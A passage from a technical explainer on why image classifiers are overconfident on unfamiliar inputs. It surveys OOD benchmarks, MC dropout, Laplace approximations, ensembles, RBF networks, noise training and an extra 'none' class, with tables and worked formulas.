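| Textures | far | 87.2% | 50.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 88.9% | 37.4% |
| iNaturalist | far | 91.7% | 29.6% |

With that threshold, nearly three in ten of the iNaturalist pictures would still pass as normal, even though the AUROC is 91.7%. The threshold could be well below 0.9, so passing it doesn't mean the network was nearly certain.

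Some older benchmark scores for ImageNet need correcting. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in *In or Out?* (2023) that more than half of the pictures in some supposedly unfamiliar test sets contained an object from an ImageNet class. A network that confidently recognised such an object was right, but the benchmark counted its confidence as a failure. They built NINCO as a replacement and checked every picture in it by hand.

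The hardest current test uses mislabelled photographs from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) reviewed validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project could not place in any of the thousand classes. They kept 655 whose subject they could identify as something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a related species.

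Softmax confidence did poorly on these photographs with all eight networks they tried:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC | Share that passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 71.8% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 75.3% | 80.2% |

A score assigned at random would let 95% through, so the best of these results is only moderately better than chance. Scale didn't help much either. DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and was pretrained on a collection of well over a billion images, but its AUROC is only 3.5 points higher.

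The set is deliberately extreme, because every photograph in it had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried 21 other measures of uncertainty on each network, and even the best combination of measure and network failed to flag 64.4% of the photographs. Near-OOD pictures are hard for post-hoc scores in general, not just for the softmax.

### A missing alternative

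Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight networks that match images with text. These networks classify a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes and applying a softmax to the similarities. With the thousand ImageNet names, screening by softmax confidence failed to reject an average of 41.8% of unfamiliar plants, 60.9% of NINCO images and 79.7% of the mislabelled photographs.

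They then added the correct names of the unfamiliar subjects to the list and scored each photograph by the share of its total similarity that went to the original thousand names. On average, only 13.8% of the mislabelled photographs now passed as normal. This method is impossible in practice because it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar subjects will appear, but it shows that the networks' features did distinguish most of these subjects from the ImageNet classes. A softmax over the original list compares only the names on it, so it may favour "electric ray" for a photograph of a barb because no other listed name is a closer match.

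This complicates Pearce and colleagues' diagnosis. Their ResNets seemed to lose most of their AUROC because unfamiliar and normal pictures shared the same features. For these image-and-text networks, the larger problem was that the list of classes had no suitable alternative. The difference may arise because the image-and-text networks were trained much more broadly, which gives them features for many things besides the thousand classes.

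Narrow training seems to have the opposite effect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that OOD detection methods, including softmax confidence, get worse when the training data come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. Standard benchmarks don't show this because CIFAR and ImageNet contain varied images. Pearce and colleagues' 98.4% for tissue samples doesn't contradict this finding, since their network was pretrained on ImageNet and the unfamiliar images were of satellite views, pets, flowers and bean leaves.

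### Which kind of distance the 2016 drawing fits

Gal and Ghahramani's rising line describes inputs much larger in scale than the training data fairly well. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network eventually makes the network highly confident, and Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same effect when they gave maxout networks out-of-range noise. Networks that normalize their features just before the output are an exception, because the normalization limits how confident they can be.

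The extrapolation argument does not describe inputs well when only their content is unfamiliar. If confidence rose with strangeness, the strangest pictures would be the hardest to detect. The ResNet-50 results show the opposite, with an AUROC of 91.7% on iNaturalist and 73.2% on SSB-hard, whose classes are much closer to ImageNet's. Some pictures, such as the speckled faces, do produce features beyond the normal range, but they seem to account for a minority of the failures.

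The cat on Gal's dog-breed website is a near-OOD picture. A network might well name a breed with 0.99 confidence, most likely because a cat has fur, whiskers and pointed ears, as many dogs do. A photograph of a teapot has less in common with any dog, and the network would probably be less confident about it.

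## Averaging over many networks instead of trusting one

When a network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog breed, its output doesn't show that an equally well-trained network might give a different label. Gal and Ghahramani proposed using many functions that fit the training data, passing each one's output through the softmax, and averaging the probabilities. Where the functions give different predictions, the average is less confident than the most confident of them.

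The four functions from the earlier worked example match between −1 and 1, so averaging changes nothing there. At *x* = 5, their probabilities for class 1 range from 0.0001 to 0.9999997 and average 0.61. Averaging their logits first would give 2.25, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.90, because one very large logit, 15, outweighs the others. Applying the softmax before averaging limits this effect, since no function can contribute a probability above 1.

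The individual outputs are worth keeping too, because an average of 0.5 can come from functions that all give 0.5 or from confident functions that disagree. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases.

### MC dropout as a procedure

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At every training step it switches off each hidden unit with some probability, such as 0.5, so the network can't rely too much on any one unit. After training, people normally keep all the units on and scale the weights down to compensate, which leaves a single deterministic network. MC dropout ("MC" stands for Monte Carlo, or random sampling) keeps the random switching:

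1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Give it the new input, switch units off at random and record the softmax output.
3. Repeat this *T* times, choosing the units afresh each time.
4. Average the *T* outputs to get the class probabilities, and check how widely they scatter.

In symbols, if $\omega_t$ stands for the weights that remain in pass *t* and *f* for the logits,

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\omega_t}(x)\big)$$

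Each choice of which units to keep defines one function, so a network with 50 units that dropout can switch off contains 2<sup>50</sup> functions, about a quadrillion. On the web page for *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal points out that plots often hide these individual functions. Sampling new units for every input produces a jagged curve, while keeping the same units for all inputs shows a smooth function.

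Averaging takes *T* passes through the network instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

Scaling the weights takes less computation than running many networks, but it averages before the softmax when it should average after. If dropout acts only just before the last layer, scaling that layer's weights produces exactly the average logits. The softmax is then applied to those averages, as in the calculation that gave 0.90 instead of 0.61.

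### The variational reading

Switching units off at random is an unusual way to express uncertainty, and its justification comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the training data. The resulting posterior gives more probability to weights that explain the labels well, and the ideal prediction averages the softmax over this posterior. Computing the posterior is generally infeasible for neural networks, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, *q*, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible.

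In Gal and Ghahramani's version, each layer has a matrix *M* of adjustable weights, and a random draw from *q* is *M* with some columns set to zero. Zeroing a column has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Making *q* close to the posterior then amounts to minimizing

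$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where *X* and *Y* are the training inputs and labels and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The integral rewards weights that predict the labels well, and the KL term keeps *q* near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani estimate the integral with one random choice of which units to drop per training example, which for a classifier gives the usual cross-entropy loss under dropout. They approximate the KL term by weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The sum is the loss that people already minimize when they train with dropout and weight decay, so anyone who has trained such a network has already fitted *q* and can use MC dropout without retraining.

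The 2016 paper derives this for a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built in layers. Gal and Ghahramani's companion paper, *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, extends the argument to Bayesian versions of arbitrary networks, including convolutional ones. In that paper, averaging the passes also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The derivation shows that dropout training looks for a good *q* among distributions of this form, but not that any of them is close to the true posterior. Most later criticism concerns this gap.

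### The rotated digit and the carbon dioxide record

Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST, then ran it 100 times on each of 12 images of the same 1, rotated progressively further. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images labelled 5, the softmax outputs covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could have returned "5" with high confidence, but the spread over 100 passes shows that the prediction is uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person to label such images.

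This is a good illustration, but it doesn't measure how much averaging helps. Gal and Ghahramani plotted the hundred passes without the ordinary network's output, which may also have shown low confidence on these images. They also applied dropout only before the last layer, so all hundred passes computed the same features and differed only in which of them the last layer used.

The carbon dioxide experiment tests extrapolation more directly. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, then used them to extrapolate the record. None of the networks reproduced its seasonal cycle. At a distant point, the ordinary dropout network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's average there was also senseless, but the individual passes varied widely, which showed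 that the prediction was unreliable.

The disagreement kept growing with distance from the data for ReLU units but stayed bounded for tanh units. The tanh disagreement was so small that Gal and Ghahramani plotted eight standard deviations instead of the usual two to make it visible. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian processes that the two kinds of network approximate. The shapes of the functions also explain it, since ReLU functions end in straight lines that keep moving apart, while the gaps between tanh functions level off.

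### How much averaging lowers the confidence

Growing disagreement doesn't guarantee low confidence in a ReLU classifier, because the average logit grows too. Suppose the functions that fit the data are straight lines through the origin, and their slopes are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. At *x* = 5, the logit then has a mean *m* of 15 and a standard deviation *s* of 10. David MacKay's approximation from 1992 gives the average probability:

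$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The approximation replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve of nearly the same shape. The average of that curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula, and the last step converts the result back to a logistic function. With the numbers above, the denominator is 6.35, the fraction is 2.36 and the probability is 0.914.

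| *x* | Single line with slope 3 | Average over the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.902 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 1 (rounded) | 0.916 |

Averaging turns odds of 3.3 million to 1 at *x* = 5 into odds of about 11 to 1. But confidence still rises with distance, and it levels off at 0.916 rather than falling towards 0.5, because *m* and *s* both grow in proportion to *x* and their ratio stays at 1.5.

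Very far from the training data, every line with a positive slope gives class 1 a probability near 1, and every line with a negative slope gives it a probability near 0. The exact average therefore approaches the share of lines with a positive slope, which is 93.3% here, so MacKay's formula is slightly off. If the standard deviation of the slope were 0.5, nearly all the lines would have a positive slope and the exact limit would be 0.999999999. Averaging over lines leaves out functions that bend outside the training range, which a neural network can produce.

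### What Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig proved

Hein and co-authors had proved that, for a ReLU network with a single set of weights, confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces the single set with a normal distribution over the weights and proves that the limiting confidence is then below 1.

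The proof is short when only the last layer's weights are random. In a two-class network, the logit is $w\cdot h$, where *h* is the vector of final-layer features. Suppose *w* has mean μ and a standard deviation of at least $s_{\min}$ in every direction. The mean logit is then at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert$, and the logit's standard deviation is at least $s_{\min}\lVert h\rVert$. After one puts these into MacKay's formula, the length of *h* cancels in the limit:

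$$\text{confidence} \le \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{s_{\min}\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right)$$

With μ = 3 and $s_{\min}$ = 2, this gives the 0.916 from the table. A similar bound holds when all the layers are random.

The theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes and a normal distribution over the weights, and it uses MacKay's approximation in place of the exact average. The version for all layers also treats the logit as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Any normal distribution with some spread in every direction will do, even if it does not come from Bayes' theorem. The bound can also be high. If μ has length 10 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.5, the bound is so close to 1 that the theorem offers no practical protection.

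Kristiadi and colleagues obtained their distributions with the Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. Engineers can apply it to a network that is already trained. Under MacKay's approximation, it never changes the predicted class in a two-class problem, because dividing the mean logit by a positive number can't change its sign. MC dropout doesn't guarantee that the predicted class will stay the same.

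For the experiments with more than two classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, they multiplied images of uniform noise by 2,000. The table shows the mean confidence on these inputs. The last column is for the more elaborate of two all-layer methods.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Random last layer | All layers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
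| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

Randomizing only the last layer worked very well on three of the datasets but failed on MNIST, where confidence hardly changed and the AUROC was 9.6%, far below chance. "Even just a bit" of Bayesian treatment was therefore not always enough. The method was fast, though, taking 1.7 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer method in the table.

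The test also favoured the method. Kristiadi and colleagues chose how widely the weights should vary by looking for high confidence on normal images and low confidence on uniform noise, then tested on the same kind of noise at a larger scale. More variation in the weights also lowers confidence on familiar images. When they trained networks to separate two easily confused classes, mean confidence on normal SVHN images fell from 99.4% to 80.7%.

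The gains were much smaller on unfamiliar pictures of normal brightness. With a random last layer, the AUROC rose by between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points across eight pairs of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose from 95.8% to 96.4%. A random last layer should help little here. If an unfamiliar picture produces the same final-layer features as a familiar one, every version of the last layer gives both pictures the same probabilities, and so does the average. Averaging would therefore still classify Pearce and colleagues' digits as ankle boots when their features matched those of ankle boots.

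### Bringing the confidence down to uniform

The confidence in the straight-line example levels off at 0.916 because the logit's standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. A follow-up by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, adds a source of variation that grows faster. This source is an infinite set of extra ReLU units with random weights, which switch on one after another as the input moves away from the origin. Their sum has a mean of zero and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance.

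Adding a variance of 0.1*x*³ to the straight-line example leaves the confidence at *x* = 1 almost unchanged, at 0.865 instead of 0.867. The confidence is 0.90 at *x* = 5, then falls to 0.78 at *x* = 100 and 0.54 at *x* = 10,000. The mean logit grows like *x* while its standard deviation eventually grows like *x*<sup>1.5</sup>, so the fraction in MacKay's formula shrinks to zero. Kristiadi and co-authors use a multi-class version of MacKay's approximation to prove that, for any number of classes *C*, the probability of each class tends to 1/*C* along every ray.

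The extra units contribute almost nothing near the data, so one can add them after training. In experiments with scaled-up test images, the confidence fell to the uniform value at fairly small multiples. Without the extra units, the confidence on MNIST stayed far above the uniform value of 0.1.

The extra variance in the input space does little for unfamiliar pictures, which aren't far from the origin. Kristiadi and co-authors therefore added similar units at the hidden layers, so that unusual features also increase the variance. They measured the share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal at a threshold that 95% of normal images pass, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images:

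| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Random last layer | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| Random last layer with extra units | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The figures in the last row come from networks tuned on artificial noise images as well as normal ones. Tuning on normal images alone gave 3.9% on MNIST and 65.8% on CIFAR-100, so the large gain on MNIST doesn't depend on the noise images. On CIFAR-100, most unfamiliar images still passed.

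### Does dropout respond to the amount of data?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate, but Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions doesn't. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an error in the original derivation but kept its conclusion. They proved that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so its spread is the same for one copy of a dataset as for a thousand.

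Their proof assumes a fixed penalty on the weights, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty weakens as data are added. Osband and colleagues' simplest example avoids this complication. A linear network estimates the mean of some numbers by adding up *d* units, each of which stays on with probability *p*. The ratio of the standard deviation of its predictions to their mean is

$$\frac{s}{m} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

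With ten units and *p* = 0.5, the ratio of the standard deviation to the prediction is 0.32, so a prediction of 10 has a standard deviation of 3.2 whether there are ten observations or ten million. The penalty affects the prediction but not this ratio. If the observations average zero, the standard deviation is also zero, even with only two observations.

This also matters far from the data, where the limiting confidence depends on the ratio of *m* to *s*. In this example, going from 10 units to 100 raises that ratio from 3.2 to 10 without adding any evidence. Units in a real network partly cancel one another, so the formula doesn't carry over directly, but the dropout rate and the network's width will still affect the uncertainty MC dropout estimates.

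Predictions whose spread never shrinks can lead to bad decisions. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two slot machines by drawing one dropout prediction each time. They prove that the agent keeps choosing the worse machine with at least some fixed probability, however long it plays. Gal and Ghahramani had seen something similar in a simple simulated world. Their dropout agent reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, against 175 for an agent that explored at random, but it seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. They explain that it was still sampling random moves.

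Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replied in *Concrete Dropout*. They accept that the dropout rate has to fall as data accumulate, and call the effect of a fixed rate a "degeneracy". Their method replaces dropout's on–off switch with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. They tested it on noisy points from the line *y* = 2*x* + 8. The learned rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell as well.

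This answers the simplest form of the objection, but an existing dropout network must be retrained with the new method to give good uncertainty estimates. Osband and colleagues also note that learning the dropout rate does not guarantee how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it is to the exact Bayesian answer.

Predictive uncertainty may not shrink with more data even when it is calculated exactly. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, made exact calculation possible by restricting the inner weights of small networks to a finite list of candidates. When they built the list from weights that explained the training data equally well, the predictive uncertainty did not fall as the training set, the size of the inputs and the network grew in proportion. Some of the extra data goes towards determining the larger network, so Osband's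 duplicated dataset, where the network stays the same size, is a clearer case.

### Gaps between clusters of data

An input can lie between two clusters of training data and still be far from both. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and Burt (2019) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that in some simple cases, neither MC dropout nor a mean-field approximation, which gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, can be much more uncertain in such a gap than at its edges.

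For dropout on the hidden units, a short calculation shows why. If the output is a weighted sum of units $h_i(x)$ with weights $w_i$, and each unit stays on with probability *p*, the variance of the output is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\,h_i(x)^2$$

A ReLU unit's output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square is convex (bowl-shaped). A sum of convex functions is also convex, and a convex function between two points never exceeds the higher of its values at those points. So if the variance is low at two clusters, it must be low everywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. Beyond the clusters, the variance can grow, as it did for the carbon dioxide record.

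Foong and Burt found strong experimental evidence that exact Bayesian inference does not have this fault, so they attribute it to the approximations. They also proved that deeper networks can represent high uncertainty in the gap with either method. But training doesn't necessarily produce that uncertainty, and similar failures persisted in their experiments with deeper networks.

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference fails in such gaps, whereas a decades-old form of the Laplace approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights, does far better. It also criticises the usual tests of these methods on standard regression datasets, because the standard training and test splits don't adequately check for this failure. Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two rival methods on ten such datasets, and MC dropout had the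 best predictive likelihood on all of them. Those results support MC dropout on test data like the training data, but they are weak evidence about how it behaves in gaps or at distant points.

### Deep ensembles

The Laplace approximation describes the weights near one trained solution. In Fisher and Marzouk's small networks, different inner weights that fitted the training data well often led to clearly different predictions, so an approximation around any one of them would understate the uncertainty. Their finite list of candidates may exaggerate the gaps between these predictions, but they argue that even if a fuller list filled those gaps, the predictions from a single solution would still look too certain.

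Lakshminarayanan and co-authors proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Engineers train several networks, perhaps five, from different random starting weights to obtain different solutions, then average their softmax outputs. The method requires no prior distribution and no change to the networks, but it multiplies the computation needed for training.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of Bayesian and other methods for classification under dataset shift, where test data differ from the training data, for example because conditions have changed over time. They measured calibration as well as accuracy, because a classifier that becomes less accurate under shift should also become less confident. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* describes deep ensembles as a strong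 baseline for tests of this kind. In that paper's own test on unfamiliar images, however, the ensemble beat the single network on MNIST and SVHN but did worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The members of an ensemble may not disagree where data are missing. Osband and colleagues demonstrate this with 11 points evenly spaced from −1 to 1, whose values are all 0 except for a 5 at the right-hand end. Networks with different starting weights fitted the points exactly and made nearly the same predictions both inside and outside that range. Bootstrapping, which trains each network on its own random resample of the data, made the predictions differ widely to the right of the range, because some resamples omitted the 5, but hardly at all to the left, because the points near that end were 0 in every resample.

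Osband and colleagues' remedy is to add to each network a second one with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The sums therefore agree at the training points. Elsewhere, training doesn't require the first network to cancel out the second, and because the second network is different in each pair, the sums tend to diverge. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a version of this procedure, which also adds random noise to the training targets, produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

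*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places the prior on the distribution that produced the data, instead of on the network's weights or on a fixed partner network. When this prior has zero strength, the method becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observed examples random weights. With a stronger prior, assumptions about unobserved data can also influence the networks, which plain resampling doesn't allow.

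## Classifiers built to lose confidence with distance

Averaging requires several networks, or many runs of one. Researchers have also tried to make a single network lose confidence away from its training data. These attempts also test the extrapolation argument, because if high confidence comes from log-odds that can grow without limit, limiting the log-odds should remove it.

### Units that respond only near stored points

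RBF (radial basis function) networks limit the log-odds most directly. The logit of class *k* is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

where $x_l$ is a training example, $\alpha_{kl}$ is its weight for class *k*, and γ controls how quickly the response fades with distance. Far from every training example, all the terms are close to zero, and so are all the logits.

Hein and colleagues quantify this in their Theorem 3.2. Let *r* be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let *A* be the largest of these sums. No two logits can then differ by more than $Ae^{-\gamma r^2}$. With *K* classes, every probability is within ε of 1/*K* if

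$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

For ten classes, *A* = 1,000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 3.04. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 raises the distance only to 4.02.

The theorem covers inputs that are far away in scale, but its usefulness for unfamiliar pictures depends on γ. Changing ten pixels from black to white moves an image by √10, or 3.16, so with γ = 1 the network would give all classes nearly equal probability for any handwritten 7 that differs this much from every stored digit. With γ = 0.01, the required distance is 30.4. Two images of 784 pixels can be at most 28 apart, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about any valid image.

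An RBF network still has a softmax and log-odds that are linear in its hidden units' outputs, but those outputs can't grow.

### Why RBF networks fell out of use

A plain RBF network generalizes poorly because, as in the pixel example, another person's 7 can easily differ from every stored one by ten pixels. A larger γ makes this worse, and a smaller one weakens the protection. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) states that older methods based on such distances never scaled to high-dimensional data because nobody had a good enough measure of similarity.

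One way to avoid this is to measure distances between learned features. LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998, compared an image's features with one stored vector per class. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes the tricks needed to train LeNet-5. The network's designers copied each class's vector from a small bitmap of the character and rescaled the preceding units so that these didn't saturate and stop learning. The tricks suited MNIST but were hard to reuse elsewhere. A later group replaced the distance-based (RBF) output with a softmax and cross-entropy, which trained faster and was slightly more accurate, and the softmax became standard.

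### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues kept the ReLU network and changed its training. In their simpler method, CEDA, half of every training batch is noise images, and the loss penalizes the highest class probability on them. They make the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast.

Random samples can miss the places where confidence is high. ACET, short for adversarial confidence enhancing training, therefore searches around each noise image for the version on which the classifier is most confident, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalizes the classifier's confidence on that version. The search takes 40 steps, which makes training much slower.

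The next table compares ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order within each cell. The first row gives test error, and the other rows give mean confidence, all in percent. "Adversarial noise" is noise altered to raise confidence, with a longer search than the one used in training. "Adversarial samples" are altered test images.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
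| Test error | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 3.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 8.9 / 8.9 / 8.4 | 32.0 / 32.7 / 32.2 |
| Normal images | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 98 | 95 / 95 / 95 | 75 / 73 / 73 |
| Noise | 46 / 10 / 10 | 72 / 10 / 10 | 83 / 10 / 10 | 61 / 1 / 1 |
| Adversarial noise | 100 / 10 / 16 | 100 / 95 / 10 | 100 / 99 / 11 | 100 / 99 / 1 |
| Adversarial samples | 100 / 99 / 85 | 100 / 100 / 37 | 100 / 100 / 63 | 100 / 100 / 86 |

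Both methods brought confidence on ordinary noise down to the minimum, but only ACET did so reliably on adversarial noise. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial samples, although it had never trained on any. Neither method changed test error much.

The results for unfamiliar pictures were less even:

| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Mean confidence (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
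| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 65 / 37 / 24 | 97.2 / 99.4 / 99.8 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82 / 79 / 75 | 88.3 / 89.5 / 91.2 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 72 / 36 / 15 | 94.5 / 98.4 / 99.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 73 / 55 / 44 | 93.8 / 96.0 / 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80 / 33 / 26 | 85.0 / 97.8 / 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76 / 76 / 76 | 85.6 / 85.0 / 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 57 / 29 / 23 | 71.0 / 87.4 / 91.2 |
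| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56 / 55 / 53 | 71.8 / 71.1 / 72.0 |

Training on noise helped with pictures very different from the training classes but did almost nothing for similar ones. Photographs from CIFAR-100 have much the same textures and shapes as those from CIFAR-10, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 can learn to give noise low confidence without becoming less confident on CIFAR-100.

ACET didn't prevent high confidence on extremely scaled inputs either. When Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on ACET networks, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 28.1 to 49.8 for SVHN, from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> for MNIST. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. As their theorem predicts, training can move the region of high confidence further out but can't remove it from a ReLU network.

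### Training on ambiguous pictures

Noise looks unlike any real picture, so training on pictures that fall between classes might help more. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, construct such pictures in four steps:

1. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each training image into a short code and learns to turn codes back into images.
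2. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass at the lowest total cost, assigns a cloud of random points to these codes in equal shares. This divides the cloud into cells, one for each code.
3. At a border between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another. The method keeps the 10% of borders where the two codes point in the most different directions.
4. It mixes the two codes at each of these borders and decodes the mixture into an ambiguous image.

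The classifier then trains on equal numbers of normal and ambiguous images, with a loss meant to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the ambiguous ones.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on house numbers and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 pictures, where ACET had brought no improvement in 2019. The method therefore works better than ACET on pictures similar to the training data. But test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, so Tang and colleagues' statement that accuracy doesn't suffer is too generous.

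The gains on ImageNet were small. Mean confidence on iNaturalist pictures fell from 35.8% to 31.0%, and the share that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of normal images fell from 52.8% to 49.2%. For pictures of textures, that share rose slightly. The calibration results are inconsistent. Tang and colleagues report a mean confidence of 88.9% and an accuracy of 73.6% on normal ImageNet images, which implies an expected calibration error of at least 15%, but they report an error of 2.7%.

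They also reran ACET, and confidence on adversarial noise again fell to 10% on CIFAR-10, but confidence on house numbers was 82.2%, compared with 26.3% in 2019. ACET's effect therefore seems more dependable on adversarial noise than on real pictures. The optimal-transport method has no guarantee for inputs scaled up by a large factor, and Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to the ReLU networks it trains.

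### An extra class that outgrows the others

Adding a "none of these" class is an obvious alternative, but an ordinary extra class doesn't get round the theorem. Its logit is also a straight line along a distant ray, and another class may have a steeper slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore square the features in the extra class's logit:

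$$z_{\text{none}} = \sum_j u_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad u_j > 0$$

An original class's logit can grow without limit only if some features do, and the squared features in the extra class's logit then grow faster. Rashid and colleagues prove that no original class's confidence can tend to 1 as the input grows, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition, the extra class eventually becomes the predicted class along almost every ray.

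Suppose there is one feature *h*, two original classes with logits 3*h* and 0, and an extra class with logit 0.5*h*² − 5. At *h* = 1, the leading class has a probability of 0.95. At *h* = 5, its probability is 0.9994, because the extra class's logit is still well below its own. The extra class's logit exceeds the leading class's at about *h* = 7.4, and by *h* = 10 the original class's probability is about 0.0000003. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit, and confidence can still be high at intermediate distances. The log-odds between the two original classes also remain linear in *h*, since the method only adds a class.

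Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images and tested it on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise shifted by 10,000 in a random direction. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of these inputs as normal, while networks with the squared extra class accepted none. Results with a linear extra class were erratic. CIFAR-100 networks with it accepted an average of 20% of the inputs, with an error bar of the same size, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce.

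On valid images, the two kinds of extra class did about equally well. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that passed, averaged over six test sets, two of which were noise:

| Training data | Ordinary network | Linear extra class | Squared extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
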